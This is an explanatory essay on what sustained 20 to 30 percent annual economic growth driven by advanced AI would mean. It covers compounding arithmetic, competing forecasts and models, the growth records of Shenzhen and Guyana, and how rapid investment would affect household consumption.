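# What Sustained 20 to 30 Percent Annual Economic Growth Would Mean for Everyday Life

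## What does growth of 20 to 30 percent a year mean, and who expects it?

Economic growth is the increase over time in an economy's output. Economists usually measure it by real gross domestic product (real GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year, corrected for changes in the general price level. Without the correction, output would seem to double if every price doubled. Real GDP divided by the population, or GDP per head, is the usual measure of average income. It has grown by about 2 percent a year in the richest countries since 1900, and total GDP grows a little faster wherever the population is growing. The US Federal Reserve's median projection for growth in 2027 is 2.4 percent, according to The News International's *Elon Musk’s 2027 AI forecast* (2026).

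Some people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do, could make economies grow by 20 to 30 percent a year. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, introduced the usual definition of "explosive growth" as world output rising by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times today's pace. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra used a slightly lower threshold, 20 to 30 percent, to define "transformative" AI. The central case below is growth of 25 percent a year, compared with 2.5 percent.

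### The arithmetic of compounding

An economy that grows at an annual rate *g* is (1 + *g*)^*n* times its original size after *n* years. It doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 10 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 28 years | 1.3 times | 2.1 times |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 times | 237 times |
| 25% | 3.1 years | 9.3 times | 808 times |
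| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 times | 2,620 times |

After thirty years, an economy growing at 30 percent a year would be about eleven times the size of one that started equal and grew at 20 percent, so loose rounding can cause large errors at these speeds. In *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, the economics columnist Tim Harford (2025) wrote that at 20 percent an economy would double three times a decade, and that children would grow up to be about 500 times richer than their parents. With thirty years between the generations, three doublings a decade make nine doublings, or a factor of 512. But at 20 percent an economy doubles only 2.6 times a decade, which makes the exact factor 237. Reaching 512 would take growth of 23 percent. The same sort of rounding makes little difference in Harford's other example, growth of 7 percent, where the column has children eight times richer and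 the exact figure is 7.6. Harford's argument doesn't depend on the difference, but anyone who wants to estimate wages or house prices from such growth needs to do the calculation properly.

These multiples apply to total output. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, explains in a companion post to Davidson's report that world output is the number of people times their average income. Output can therefore double if either one does. For most of history, a good part of growth came from having more people. At 25 percent a year, that part would be negligible. If the population grew by 0.5 percent, output per person would still rise by more than 24 percent.

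People have poor intuition for growth rates, so the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas, in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), recommend first asking how much richer people will be in, say, 15 years, and then working out the rate. Twice as rich sounds like a lot, but it takes growth of only 4.7 percent a year. Ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent, and another 15 years at that rate makes people a hundred times as rich. Predicting 25 percent growth a year means expecting people in 2041 to be 28 times as rich as they are now.

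A slow start raises the growth rate needed later, as Moll and Imas also point out. If the economy grows by 2.5 percent a year for the first five of those 15 years, it must then grow by about 24 percent a year for the remaining ten to end up ten times as rich.

Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed Davidson's report, compared such a multiple with past growth. American income per head is now about 100 times the level below which people starve, and it took all of human history to get there. Jones estimated that 25 years at 30 percent would multiply income by a further 1,000, so people would have to live through all the technological gains of history, including airplanes, open-heart surgery and smartphones, ten times over. He got 1,000 by rounding the doubling time down to 2.5 years; the exact multiple is 706. The forecast looks less extreme if one counts doublings instead. Income doubled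 between six and seven times in rising from the starvation threshold to the present American level, and 25 years at 30 percent would add nine and a half doublings. That is about one and a half human histories of growth instead of ten, which is still a lot for 25 years.

Davidson replied that some of the growth would require no new inventions. A few people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, while average world income is around $10,000. Giving everyone $1 million worth a year would raise world output a hundredfold, which would take about 18 years at 30 percent annual growth. This argument works well for things that factories and software can supply, but less well for a house on the best street in town or the hours of other people's attention that $1 million a year buys.

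The economist Matt Clancy, quoted in the American Enterprise Institute's *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction*, observed that growth of 20 percent a year would fit about 90 years of progress at the familiar 2 percent into a decade. Clancy added that people went from covered wagons to rocket ships in 90 years.

### Why some growth models yield such rates

The case for explosive growth rests on ordinary growth theory. In a textbook model, an economy produces output using capital (machines and buildings), labor and technology. People invest part of the output, which adds to the stock of capital. But if a country doubles its machines without doubling its workers, its output less than doubles, because at some point nobody is free to run the next machine. Investment alone therefore cannot keep growth going. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments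 on both sides in 2023. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, summarized their review in *Explosive Growth from AI*, which identifies labor as probably the only key input that an economy cannot readily scale up as it grows. It takes twenty years to raise a worker, and people have not chosen to have more children as they have become richer.

AI that does the work of people would remove this limit. A firm can order more data centers and robots as it orders other equipment, so an economy could accumulate labor by investing. More output would then pay for more artificial workers, who would make more output.

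A simple formula shows how far this takes the argument. If machines can do every task, output rises in proportion to capital, and with technology held fixed the growth rate is

*g* = *s* × (*Y*/*K*) − *d*,

where *s* is the share of output that people invest, *Y*/*K* is the yearly output from each dollar of capital, and *d* is the share of capital that wears out each year. Take rough values for a rich country today: investment of 25 percent, a third of a dollar of output per dollar of capital, and wear of 5 percent. The formula gives a little over 3 percent, which is no explosion at all. Growth of 25 percent would require, for example, that people invest 30 percent of output in capital that yields its own cost in output every year. So it is not enough for machines to replace workers. They must also be very cheap for what they produce, and keep getting cheaper or at least stay that way as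 the economy uses up its best sites and ores.

The second half of the case concerns research. Davidson describes the long history of growth as a feedback loop: more ideas led to more output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. World growth first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. From about 1880, people in richer countries responded to higher incomes by having fewer children, which broke the loop, and growth in the leading economies settled at a steady rate. AI systems that could do research would restore the loop, except that output would go towards building more AI systems instead of supporting more people.

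Jones did not accept the historical precedent, because the claim that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent, depends on which ancient rate one starts from. If growth was once zero, the ratio is infinite and proves nothing. Jones thought history shows only that growth can rise by about 3 percentage points, and nobody has seen it rise by 30. Davidson granted that the ratio is fragile, but answered that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to rule out growth of 3 percent, and would have been wrong. Besiroglu sided with Davidson on this in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with Clancy published in Asterisk, and called acceleration on this scale something of a historical norm. But there are very few instances of it, and the early figures are poor. The precedent is a good reason to examine the possibility of explosive growth, but weak evidence that it will happen.

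Automated research also faces the problem that new ideas have been getting harder to find. The number of researchers has grown exponentially for about 80 years, while income per person has grown only at a constant rate. Automated researchers might therefore spend much of their effort just keeping growth from slowing. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain" and that stagnation is also highly plausible. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. More recently, the literature review in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) credits a 2026 paper by Davidson with isolating the conditions under which automated AI research produces explosive growth, and describes those conditions as demanding.

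*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports simulations in which growth takes off before AI can do every task. The simulations use GATE, Epoch AI's model of the world economy. With its default settings, growth can pass 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of economically useful tasks, and it passes 30 percent once AI can do 50 to 70 percent. Potlogea and Ho then added three assumptions that slow growth: AI developers capture only part of the value they create, investors are unsure how far automation will go, and displaced workers do not move to other tasks. With these assumptions, growth at 40 percent automation fell to 12 percent a year, but it still became explosive around the point of full automation.

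The standard reply is that whatever AI cannot do will hold back the rest of the economy. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth "may be constrained not by what we do well" but by what is essential and hard to improve, a pattern economists associate with William Baumol. In the review of Davidson, Benjamin Jones gave the example of self-driving cars, which replace the driver, but a thousand more will not get anyone across town faster and may well make traffic worse.

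GATE does include a bottleneck of this kind, and stricter settings for it usually don't prevent a large acceleration. But the model leaves out robotics and the slow spread of new technology through firms, where many skeptics would expect the obstacles to be. It also matches the present poorly. Its default run has output growing by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely, and puts the optimal investment in AI for 2025 at $25 trillion. Models like this one are useful for showing that explosive growth follows from fairly conventional assumptions, but not much use for predicting when it would happen.

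### Who expects what

Published forecasts fall into two groups, with few in between. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists 14 estimates of what AI will add to annual growth. Twelve are below 3 percentage points, and the lowest, from the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, is 0.07 points. The other two are 18 points, from a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which AI can do all work within 20 years, and 30 points, from GATE. A study by the research institute RAND is one of the few that fall between the two groups. In its simulations, an economy with AI that fully replaces workers grows on average 3.8 points a year faster than one with AI that only assists them, which RAND presents as an upper bound.

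The estimates differ partly because their inputs differ. Acemoglu multiplies three estimates: AI can affect 20 percent of tasks, firms will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, and automation will cut the labor cost of each such task by 27 percent. After an allowance for costs other than labor, productivity rises by about 0.7 percent over the decade. Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula and got about 0.7 percent *a year*. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* attributes the difference to their more generous inputs.

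But different inputs to Acemoglu's formula cannot explain the gap between his estimate and 20 or 30 percent. Even if the formula covered every task in the economy, at the same cost saving, the total gain would be only about 15 percent, or 1.4 percent a year for ten years. The formula adds up savings on the work that people do now. It leaves out an artificial workforce that grows every year, which accounts for nearly all the growth in Davidson's models and in GATE. The two camps are in this sense estimating different things, which may be why they have had so little success persuading each other. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that they stay far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that their starting beliefs are the cause.

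The high forecasts come mostly from people in or near the AI companies, and they vary more than their reputation suggests. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says in *The Adolescence of Technology* that sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent a year may be possible. That only reaches the bottom of the 20 to 30 percent range, though he is often cited for explosive growth. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a meeting of the IMF and the World Bank in October 2026 that US output could go from $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030. That is an increase of 47 percent, or about 10 percent a year over four years, although The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026) describes it as nearly a doubling. Clark conceded that even this forecast sounds "very outlandish". Elon Musk's guess for 2027 is growth of 4 percent.

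Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went much further in 2024. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that growth could reach 30 percent a year and beyond, "quite possibly multiple doublings a year", once AI had automated research and then factories. He wrote that this could be delayed if regulation required human lawyers and doctors, parents still wanted human nannies, or society resisted the spread of robot factories. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has more recently advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100 percent a year, but the phrase they quote would also fit growth of 25 percent a year, at which an economy doubles three times in a decade.

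Epoch AI belongs on this side more because of its model than because of its researchers' views. Potlogea and Ho reject high confidence in either direction, and Erdil, the GATE paper's lead author, does not personally expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

The most developed case against comes from Moll and Imas, and it is not a case against AI. They believe that an explosion in what AI can do is already under way, and they accept that textbook models permit growth of any speed. Their claim concerns the next 10 to 15 years, in which they regard growth above 10 percent as extremely unlikely and 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They note that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double digits only in its "extreme" scenario. Double-digit growth, they argue, needs five things to hold at once:

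1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates, and do not shift their money to messy jobs, to services they want from a human, or to goods that need scarce materials.
3. Somebody buys the additional output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the value.
5. AI automates research and development, and technology advances explosively as a result.

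This list is persuasive partly because it is long, but the five conditions are not independent. If AI automates research quickly, it probably automates much else too. If the conditions were independent and each had a chance of a little over 72 percent, the chance of all five holding would be only 20 percent. Not every model needs all five, either. GATE includes no general growth in technology outside AI, and still produces growth above 20 percent from the number of artificial workers alone. The second and third conditions look harder to escape, because they concern what people want and can pay for, and better AI does not obviously settle either.

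Moll has bet money on the outcome, though Imas is not part of the bet. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* describes it as a bet that growth will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033, and *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the exact terms. The side betting on fast growth wins if, in any quarter through the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Measuring from the previous peak means that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The population figure includes only humans, even if statisticians later decide to count AI systems. The philosopher William MacAskill, with Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, staked $60,000 on fast growth, and Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it. At those odds, the bet favors MacAskill's side only if its chance of winning is above 20 percent.

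So a single year of 15 percent growth would cost Moll $40,000. Growth of 25 percent sustained for decades is a much stronger assumption, and a reader may reasonably think it improbable. The following sections cover how it would change everyday life.

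## Has any place grown this fast, and what was it like to live there?

Economic output in Shenzhen, a city in southern China just across the border from Hong Kong, grew by 20.7 percent a year for four decades, according to official figures. Guyana, a small country in South America, grew by an average of 47 percent a year from 2022 to 2024 as oil companies expanded production offshore. Neither figure is a good measure of how fast the average resident got richer, because about half of Shenzhen's growth came from adding people and most of Guyana's came from oil.

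### Shenzhen

In 1980 the Chinese government turned part of Shenzhen, until then a rural county, into a special economic zone, where foreign investors paid lower taxes and faced fewer rules. Published averages for the growth that followed range from about 20 to almost 26 percent a year. Xinhua's *China's Shenzhen sees 20.7 pct annual GDP growth over 4 decades* (2020) reports the mayor's figure. UN-Habitat's *The Story of Shenzhen* (2019), which the city government helped fund, gives about 20 percent for 1980 to 2016. The South China Morning Post's *How Shenzhen became China's Silicon Valley* (2020) gives 21.6 percent for 1979 to 2019, and the state magazine Beijing Review gives 25.8 percent for 1979 to 2009.

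All four averages are adjusted for inflation. Without that adjustment, growth from 1980 to 2019 would average 26.6 percent a year. The averages differ mainly because they cover different years and growth slowed over time. *Urban Growth and Sustainable Development in Shenzhen City 1980-2006* (Shen, 2008) reports growth above 30 percent in most years up to 1994, and 14 to 20 percent a year from 1995 to 2006. The averages to 2009 and to 2019 imply growth of a little under 10 percent a year in the decade between. So Shenzhen averaged the central case's 25 percent a year for about thirty years.

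The starting year also affects the average. An average of 21.6 percent from 1979 and one of 20.7 percent from 1980 can both be right only if output grew by about 64 percent in 1980 alone. But before adjusting for inflation, output rose by only 38 percent that year, from 196 million to 270 million yuan. Prices would have had to fall by a sixth to make up the difference. It is more likely that the earliest records are unreliable, which is a good reason to prefer the lower average.

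For Shenzhen from 1980 to 2019, yearly growth splits into growth in population and growth in output per head as follows:

1.207 ≈ 1.099 × 1.098.

Shenzhen's output rose 1,519-fold, and its output per head rose by 9.8 percent a year, or about 38-fold. The total and the annual rate per head come from *广东经济特区成立 40 周年发展成就* (Zhang, Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2020), a paper by government statisticians on the first forty years of the special economic zones in Guangdong, Shenzhen's province. Because the population also rose about 40-fold, from some 330,000 people to 13.2 million, output per resident took 7.4 years to double, while the city's economy doubled every 3.7 years.

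Nobody knows the population exactly. The South China Morning Post puts it at more than 16 million in 2018. If that is closer to the truth, growth per head was about 9.3 percent a year instead of 9.8, so even a large miscount makes little difference to the annual rate over four decades.

The same paper has figures for comparing Shenzhen with two other special economic zones, the cities of Zhuhai and Shantou, and with the whole province. The population column is calculated from the other two columns.

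| Growth per year, 1980–2019 | Total output | Population | Output per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | 20.7% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Zhuhai | 17.4% | 4.4% | 12.5% |
| Shantou | 12.4% | 1.6% | 10.6% |
| Guangdong province | 12.3% | 2.1% | 10.0% |

After inflation, Shenzhen's output per head grew no faster than that of Guangdong province, and more slowly than Zhuhai's. In yuan, it rose by a factor of 244, against 196 for the province, but the statisticians also deducted more inflation for Shenzhen. The city stood out for how many people it took in while keeping up with the rest of Guangdong.

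The average leaves out the largest gain many residents made, which came from moving there. By Shen's figures, output per head in 1990 was 1,644 yuan in China as a whole and 8,724 yuan in Shenzhen, more than five times as much. Growing by that factor takes nearly 18 years at 9.8 percent a year. A farm worker who took a factory job in Shenzhen earned less than the city's output per head, but the move could still change that person's life more than a decade of growth in either place would.

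Most residents had made such a move. Chinese citizens have a household registration, or *hukou*, in a particular place, and since 1984 they have been able to live and work elsewhere as temporary residents. Almost everyone in Shenzhen had local registration in 1979, but by 2000, Shen found, 82 percent did not. In 1991 the population grew by 590,000, or 35 percent, nearly all of it through migration.

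In 1981, planners projected that the special economic zone would have 400,000 residents in 1990 and a million in 2000, but it passed the first number in 1985 and the second in 1989. *Demystifying Shenzhen* (Du 2019) contrasts the planned million with an actual population of roughly 10 million in 2000, but the larger figure covers the whole city. The zone alone had about 2 million people that year by Shen's count, twice the projection, and much of the growth took place outside the area the planners had planned for.

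Du argues that the city coped because its urban villages made up for what the plans lacked. These are former farming villages that the city grew around, and Du says they provided much of the economic, social and physical infrastructure that newcomers needed. UN-Habitat presents the villages more as a problem, since rapid population growth strained housing, jobs and public services and slowed the villages' integration into the city. Both accounts can be true, because when a city's population grows by a third in a year, people have to build housing before planners have laid out the streets.

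Housing improved, but much more slowly than output. In the special economic zone, living space per person rose from 7.9 square meters in 1985 to 14.1 in 2000, or 4 percent a year. For the whole city, the official figure reached 22.8 square meters in 2004 and dropped to 18.3 in 2005, when statisticians began to count residents without local registration. The earlier figures are therefore a poor guide to conditions in the factory dormitories and rented rooms where many migrants lived. By 2009 the average had risen to 26.6 square meters, according to Beijing Review.

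The city around them changed so fast that a map was out of date within a few years. Shen reports that the built-up part of the zone covered less than 3 square kilometers before the 1980s, 48 in 1985 and 136 in 2000. Construction had not slowed four decades after the start. Builders finished 59 towers of more than 145 meters in 2018 and 56 in 2019, or about one a week.

Residents also acquired things that hardly anyone there had owned in 1979. Beijing Review lists mobile phones, air conditioners, home computers and cars, and reports that average savings deposits per person rose from 118 yuan to 64,223 yuan in 2009, not adjusted for inflation. Health care improved too, but by much less than output per head, which had risen 38-fold. Based on figures from Zhang and colleagues, the city had about two hospital beds per thousand residents in 1980 and about four in 2019.

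The same government statisticians, in an otherwise celebratory paper, list complaints about the city: traffic jams, high house prices, long distances between homes and jobs, and pollution. The South China Morning Post ranked Shenzhen among the five most expensive housing markets in China in 2020, after prices rose 17 percent. Mountains to the north and the Hong Kong border to the south limit the supply of land. Disposable income averaged 62,522 yuan per person in 2019, less than a third of output per person, because much of what an economy produces never reaches households.

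### Guyana

Guyana began producing oil at the end of 2019. The International Monetary Fund's regular review of the country, *Guyana 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025), calls its growth since 2022 the highest in the world. Output grew by an average of 47 percent a year, more than tripling in three years. Guyana has only about 800,000 people and, unlike Shenzhen, took in no great wave of migrants, so almost all of this was growth per head. By 2024 output per head was $31,000, about the level of a fairly rich country. But Guyana ranked only 95th on the United Nations' Human Development Index for 2022, which combines income with health and schooling.

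A later World Bank country note, *Guyana* (April 2026), makes it possible to separate oil from the rest of the economy. The oil figures for 2023 and 2024 come from the IMF.

| Change on the year before | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 33.8% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| Oil output | 46.8% | 57.7% | 15.8% |
| Non-oil output | 12.3% | 13.8% | 14.3% |
| Consumer prices | 2.6% | 2.7% | 3.5% |

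Guyana's total growth rate depends heavily on when new equipment starts work. The economy grew by 7.5 percent in the first half of 2025, according to the Department of Public Information's *Guyana's economy records 7.5 percent growth in the first half*. A production ship, the One Guyana, began pumping in August, and growth for the full year came to 15 percent. Few people in the capital, Georgetown, would have noticed a difference in their own lives between that year and one of 44 percent growth, because the part of the economy where most of them work grew by about 14 percent in both.

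Non-oil output is therefore the better guide to everyday life. It made up about 35 percent of GDP in 2024, or about $10,800 per person, and at its recent pace it doubles every five to six years. That is still very fast, and some of the growth comes indirectly from oil, because the government spends part of its oil revenue on roads, power and other projects and saves part in a national fund. Its capital spending in 2024 equaled 36 percent of non-oil output. Construction has led the boom, along with agriculture and manufacturing. Bank lending to households rose 22 percent in 2024, mostly for homes and vehicles.

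Inflation in Guyana has been surprisingly low for an economy growing this fast. The IMF credits tight monetary policy and a stable exchange rate, which holds down import prices, and in early 2025 its staff saw no clear signs of overheating. They also reported labor and skills shortages in various sectors, with pay rising at low double-digit rates. Someone whose pay rose by 11 percent while prices rose by 3 percent could buy about 8 percent more, which is a raise that workers in rich countries rarely see but a small fraction of the growth in GDP. The IMF expected inflation to reach 5.5 percent over the following years, as higher wages pushed up the prices of things that Guyana cannot import.

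Food prices have risen faster than prices overall. The World Bank reports that they rose 6.6 percent in 2025 and that this hurts poor households most because they spend a larger share of their money on food. Food prices rose a further 5.9 percent in early 2026, according to the Inter-American Development Bank, as cited in Kaieteur News' *Food prices fuel Guyana’s inflation* (2026).

The cost of living has become a leading political complaint, even though these numbers are not dramatic. Kaieteur News, a daily paper very critical of the country's oil contract, reported in *‘Change your eating habits’* (2026) that people were struggling to afford food, rent and other basics. At a meeting in March 2026, women described how hard it was to feed their families while oil companies' profits grew. President Irfaan Ali blamed import prices, retailers' margins and the public's new habits, saying that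 more families were shopping in supermarkets and eating in restaurants than four years before. Kaieteur News' *Citizens roast Pres. Ali for ‘tone deaf’ comments on cost-of-living* (2026) suggests that the reaction was scornful.

Ali's examples are roughly what you would expect when incomes rise, since people who can afford to cook less do so. But they describe the average family, and prices set by families with rising incomes are hard on those whose incomes have not risen. Fuel is another irritation, because Guyana exports crude oil but imports all its gasoline, diesel and cooking gas, so higher world prices raise both government revenue and what drivers pay. David Clarke, of the Guyanese broadcaster NCN, reports that Ali has made cheaper food a priority.

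The complaints about rent are harder to judge because Guyana had no official index of home prices in 2025. The IMF wanted the government to update its price statistics to keep up with the changing economy. Residents may be experiencing higher inflation than the published rate, but nobody has the data to check.

The boom has not drawn everyone into work, despite the labor shortages. World Bank figures from late 2024 show that 45 percent of women were in the labor force, compared with 68 percent of men, and that 9.3 percent of the women in the labor force could not find a job. Overall unemployment has since fallen to 6.2 percent (Martinez, 2026, *Guyana's Unemployment Falls to 6.2% as Food Prices Climb*). The government offers free training and is recruiting skilled workers abroad, but the IMF found that it struggled to get people to take the training or move to another region for work.

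The government also hands out some of the money directly. The 2025 budget raised pensions and child support, cut the income tax rate to 25 percent and made university free. About 600,000 adults were due a single payment of 100,000 Guyana dollars each, or about $480. Output per person had risen by about $9,700 in 2024, so the payment equaled about 5 percent of that year's increase. The IMF would have preferred to direct it to the poor. Ali told reporters in 2026 that "no amount of grants" would solve the cost of living.

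It is still uncertain whether growth has reduced poverty. The IMF's staff believe that public transfers have lowered the poverty rate, but the last household survey dates from 2019, before the oil money arrived, and the World Bank considers progress difficult to assess. The government planned a new survey for 2026. The size of the population is also uncertain. The IMF's country page gives 1.02 million and the World Bank gives 0.8 million, and using the higher number would lower output per head by almost a fifth. The economy has changed faster than statisticians could measure it, and the same could easily happen in other places growing 25 percent a year.

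### Has output per head ever grown by 20 percent a year for decades?

In the central case, output per head grows by about 24 percent a year. No society seems to have lived through this for decades. Among the places above, Zhuhai grew fastest over a long period. Its output per head rose 12.5 percent a year for 39 years, which made it 100 times as large. At 24 percent a year, it would have become about 4,400 times as large.

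Shenzhen's output per head grew by roughly 12 percent a year from 1979 to 2009, but it grew faster in the early years. Between 1980 and 1985 it rose by 42 percent a year in yuan, before adjusting for inflation, so real growth was above 20 percent a year unless prices were rising by more than 18 percent a year. Output per head then fell in 1986 and again in 1989.

Whole countries have grown more slowly. Japan, South Korea and China grew by roughly 7 to 10 percent a year during their best decades. Economists call this catch-up growth, because a poorer country can adopt technology that richer ones already use. Guangdong, which had about 114 million people by 2019, grew slightly faster, and is probably the most populous place to have sustained growth per head of 10 percent a year for four decades.

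Guyana may come closest to sustained growth of 20 to 30 percent a year, if only briefly. The World Bank expects its economy to grow by 16.3 percent in 2026, 23.5 percent in 2027 and 21.2 percent in 2028. If these forecasts are right, Guyana will have averaged about 30 percent a year over the seven years through 2028. But the faster growth in 2027 depends on two more oil production ships, and the World Bank expects non-oil growth to slow to 8.4 percent by 2028. Oil booms of this kind end when the fields stop expanding. Equatorial Guinea, a small oil producer in Central Africa, grew at similar rates for about a decade from the mid-1990s, and its output later shrank.

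Shenzhen and Guyana also grew while the rest of the world grew much more slowly and supplied most of what they lacked. Shenzhen's workers came from the rest of China. Foreign investors, especially from Hong Kong, brought technology and management and provided 27 percent of the investment in the city between 1981 and 2006, and more than half in some years. Shenzhen's customers were abroad too, and its exports grew from $11 million in 1980 to $242 billion in 2019, when they equaled about 60 percent of the city's output. Guyana imports its production ships, its refined fuel and some of its skilled workers, and cheap imports help keep its inflation down.

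If the whole world grew by 25 percent a year, it could not copy technology from a more advanced economy, or relieve a shortage of nurses or copper by bringing them in from a region where demand was still low. Guyana's mild inflation is therefore weak evidence that inflation would stay mild in such a world. Guyana had shortages of skilled labor and affordable food even though it could import from other countries.

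AI might replace one of these outside supplies, workers, and this is where Shenzhen's history differs most from the forecasts. Each worker who moved to the city also needed housing and a share of the output, so output grew 20.7 percent a year but only 9.8 percent per head. Robots and data centers use land and electricity but don't add to the population. If machines had done all the newcomers' work and the population had stayed at 330,000, the same growth would have raised Shenzhen's output per head to 1,519 times its starting level in 39 years.

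## Would household consumption double as often as GDP?

Household consumption doubles as often as GDP only if households keep consuming the same share of GDP. The rest goes to investment, government purchases and net exports. American households consume about 70 percent of GDP. In Shenzhen, the share was less than half as large. Growth of 25 percent a year would probably lower the consumption share for at least a few years, because building machines uses output that households could otherwise have consumed.

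### What investment leaves over

Solving the earlier growth formula for *s*, the share of output that people invest, gives

*s* = *v*(*g* + *d*),

where *v* is the capital needed for each dollar of yearly output, and *g* and *d* are again growth and wear. The *vg* part pays for additional capital and the *vd* part for replacements. With wear of 5 percent a year, people would have to invest the following shares of output.

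| Capital per dollar of yearly output | 2.5% growth | 20% growth | 25% growth | 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 22.5% | 75% | 90% | 105% |
| $2 | 15% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| $1 | 7.5% | 25% | 30% | 35% |

Rich countries today are near the top left. If capital stayed as productive as it is now, 25 percent growth would leave only a tenth of output for households and government combined, and 30 percent growth would be impossible even if nobody consumed anything. Growth of 25 percent would therefore require much more productive capital, a very small share of output going to consumption, or some of each.

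Capital can produce more if it runs for longer. American construction firms work about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, according to *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, a calculation of how fast an automated economy could grow. Robots working around the clock could get up to four times as much from the same cranes and excavators. Power companies would gain little because they already run their plant for about 140 hours a week, and houses already shelter their occupants day and night. Robots and computers wear out faster than buildings. Equipment loses 10 to 20 percent of its value a year, and at 15 percent, the 30 percent in the bottom row rises to 40 percent.

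*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) presents the results of this work for general readers. Binder used official tables of what each American industry buys from every other to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could copy itself with 2017 production methods. Such an economy would double in about a year if it reinvested everything, and in 20 months if it reinvested half. Both figures fit the formula with *v* at about 1, so growth of 25 percent would require investing roughly 30 percent of output. Households could then consume nearly as large a share of output as they do now.

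But that economy would already consist largely of machinery, metals and power plants. Today's economy would have to be converted first, and Binder expects its output to take several years to double while investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Suppose that each added dollar of annual output needs only $1 of new capital, while people keep replacing old capital at today's ratio of $3 per dollar of output. Investment would then start at 40 percent of output, with 25 percent for growth and 15 percent for replacing what wears out. A single country could let foreigners pay for the machines, as Guyana did with its oil ships, but the world could not.

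If household consumption fell overnight from 70 to 40 percent of GDP, households would consume 43 percent less, a far larger drop than in any postwar American recession. With growth of 25 percent a year, consumption would return to its old level after 2.5 years, since 1.25^2.5 is about 70/40. After 2.8 years it would pass the level it would have reached with growth of 2.5 percent a year and no fall in its share. It would double every 3.1 years, as GDP would, but stay 2.5 years behind the path it would have followed if its share had remained at 70 percent.

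A gradual decline in households' share of GDP would be much easier to bear. If the share fell from 70 to 40 percent over ten years, consumption would never drop. It would grow by about 18 percent a year and double every 4.1 years. If households kept only 7 percent of GDP, as in the top row of the table, their consumption would take more than ten years to return to its starting level, and few elected governments would survive the first year.

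Household consumption's share of GDP might also keep falling. A reader of *The AI industrial explosion part 1* asked who would be "buying a car every other day" in an economy that doubled every month. Another replied that the owners of AI could spend without limit on an arms race, and GDP includes weapons. The calculation itself gives a reason for concern, because if two countries start equal and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first can be twice the size of the second after two years. Still, for rivalry to cancel households' gains from ten years of 25 percent annual growth, it would have to cut their consumption from 70 percent of GDP to 7.5 percent.

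Ireland shows that GDP can grow much faster than consumption without any squeeze on consumption. Its GDP grew by 8.0 percent in 2025 and personal spending by 2.6 percent, according to the Central Statistics Office's *Annual National Accounts Results for Year 2025*. At those rates GDP would double in 9 years and personal spending in 27. Sectors that multinational companies dominate grew by 14.5 percent and domestic sectors by 2.2 percent. Because much of the multinationals' profit belongs to foreigners, the office also publishes a modified measure of national income, which rose 4.7 percent. The office also revised its GDP figure heavily. It put growth at 12.3 percent in March 2026 and had cut this to 8.0 by July, while its estimate for personal spending moved only from 2.9 to 2.6. A country with many foreign-owned data centers could see the same pattern on a larger scale.

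### The average household and the typical one

Even if total consumption doubles as often as GDP, most households may get none of the increase. Suppose nine households each consume $50,000 a year and a tenth consumes $150,000. Average consumption is $60,000, and the median, the amount consumed by a household in the middle of the ranking, is $50,000. If the richest household's consumption rises to $750,000 and nobody else's changes, the average doubles to $120,000 but the median stays at $50,000.

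Few households would spend all of such a windfall. The rich save a larger share of their income than others do, so if growth were very unequal, part of it would appear as extra investment. A low consumption share and an unequal distribution are therefore partly the same problem, and adding the two losses together would count some of the loss twice.

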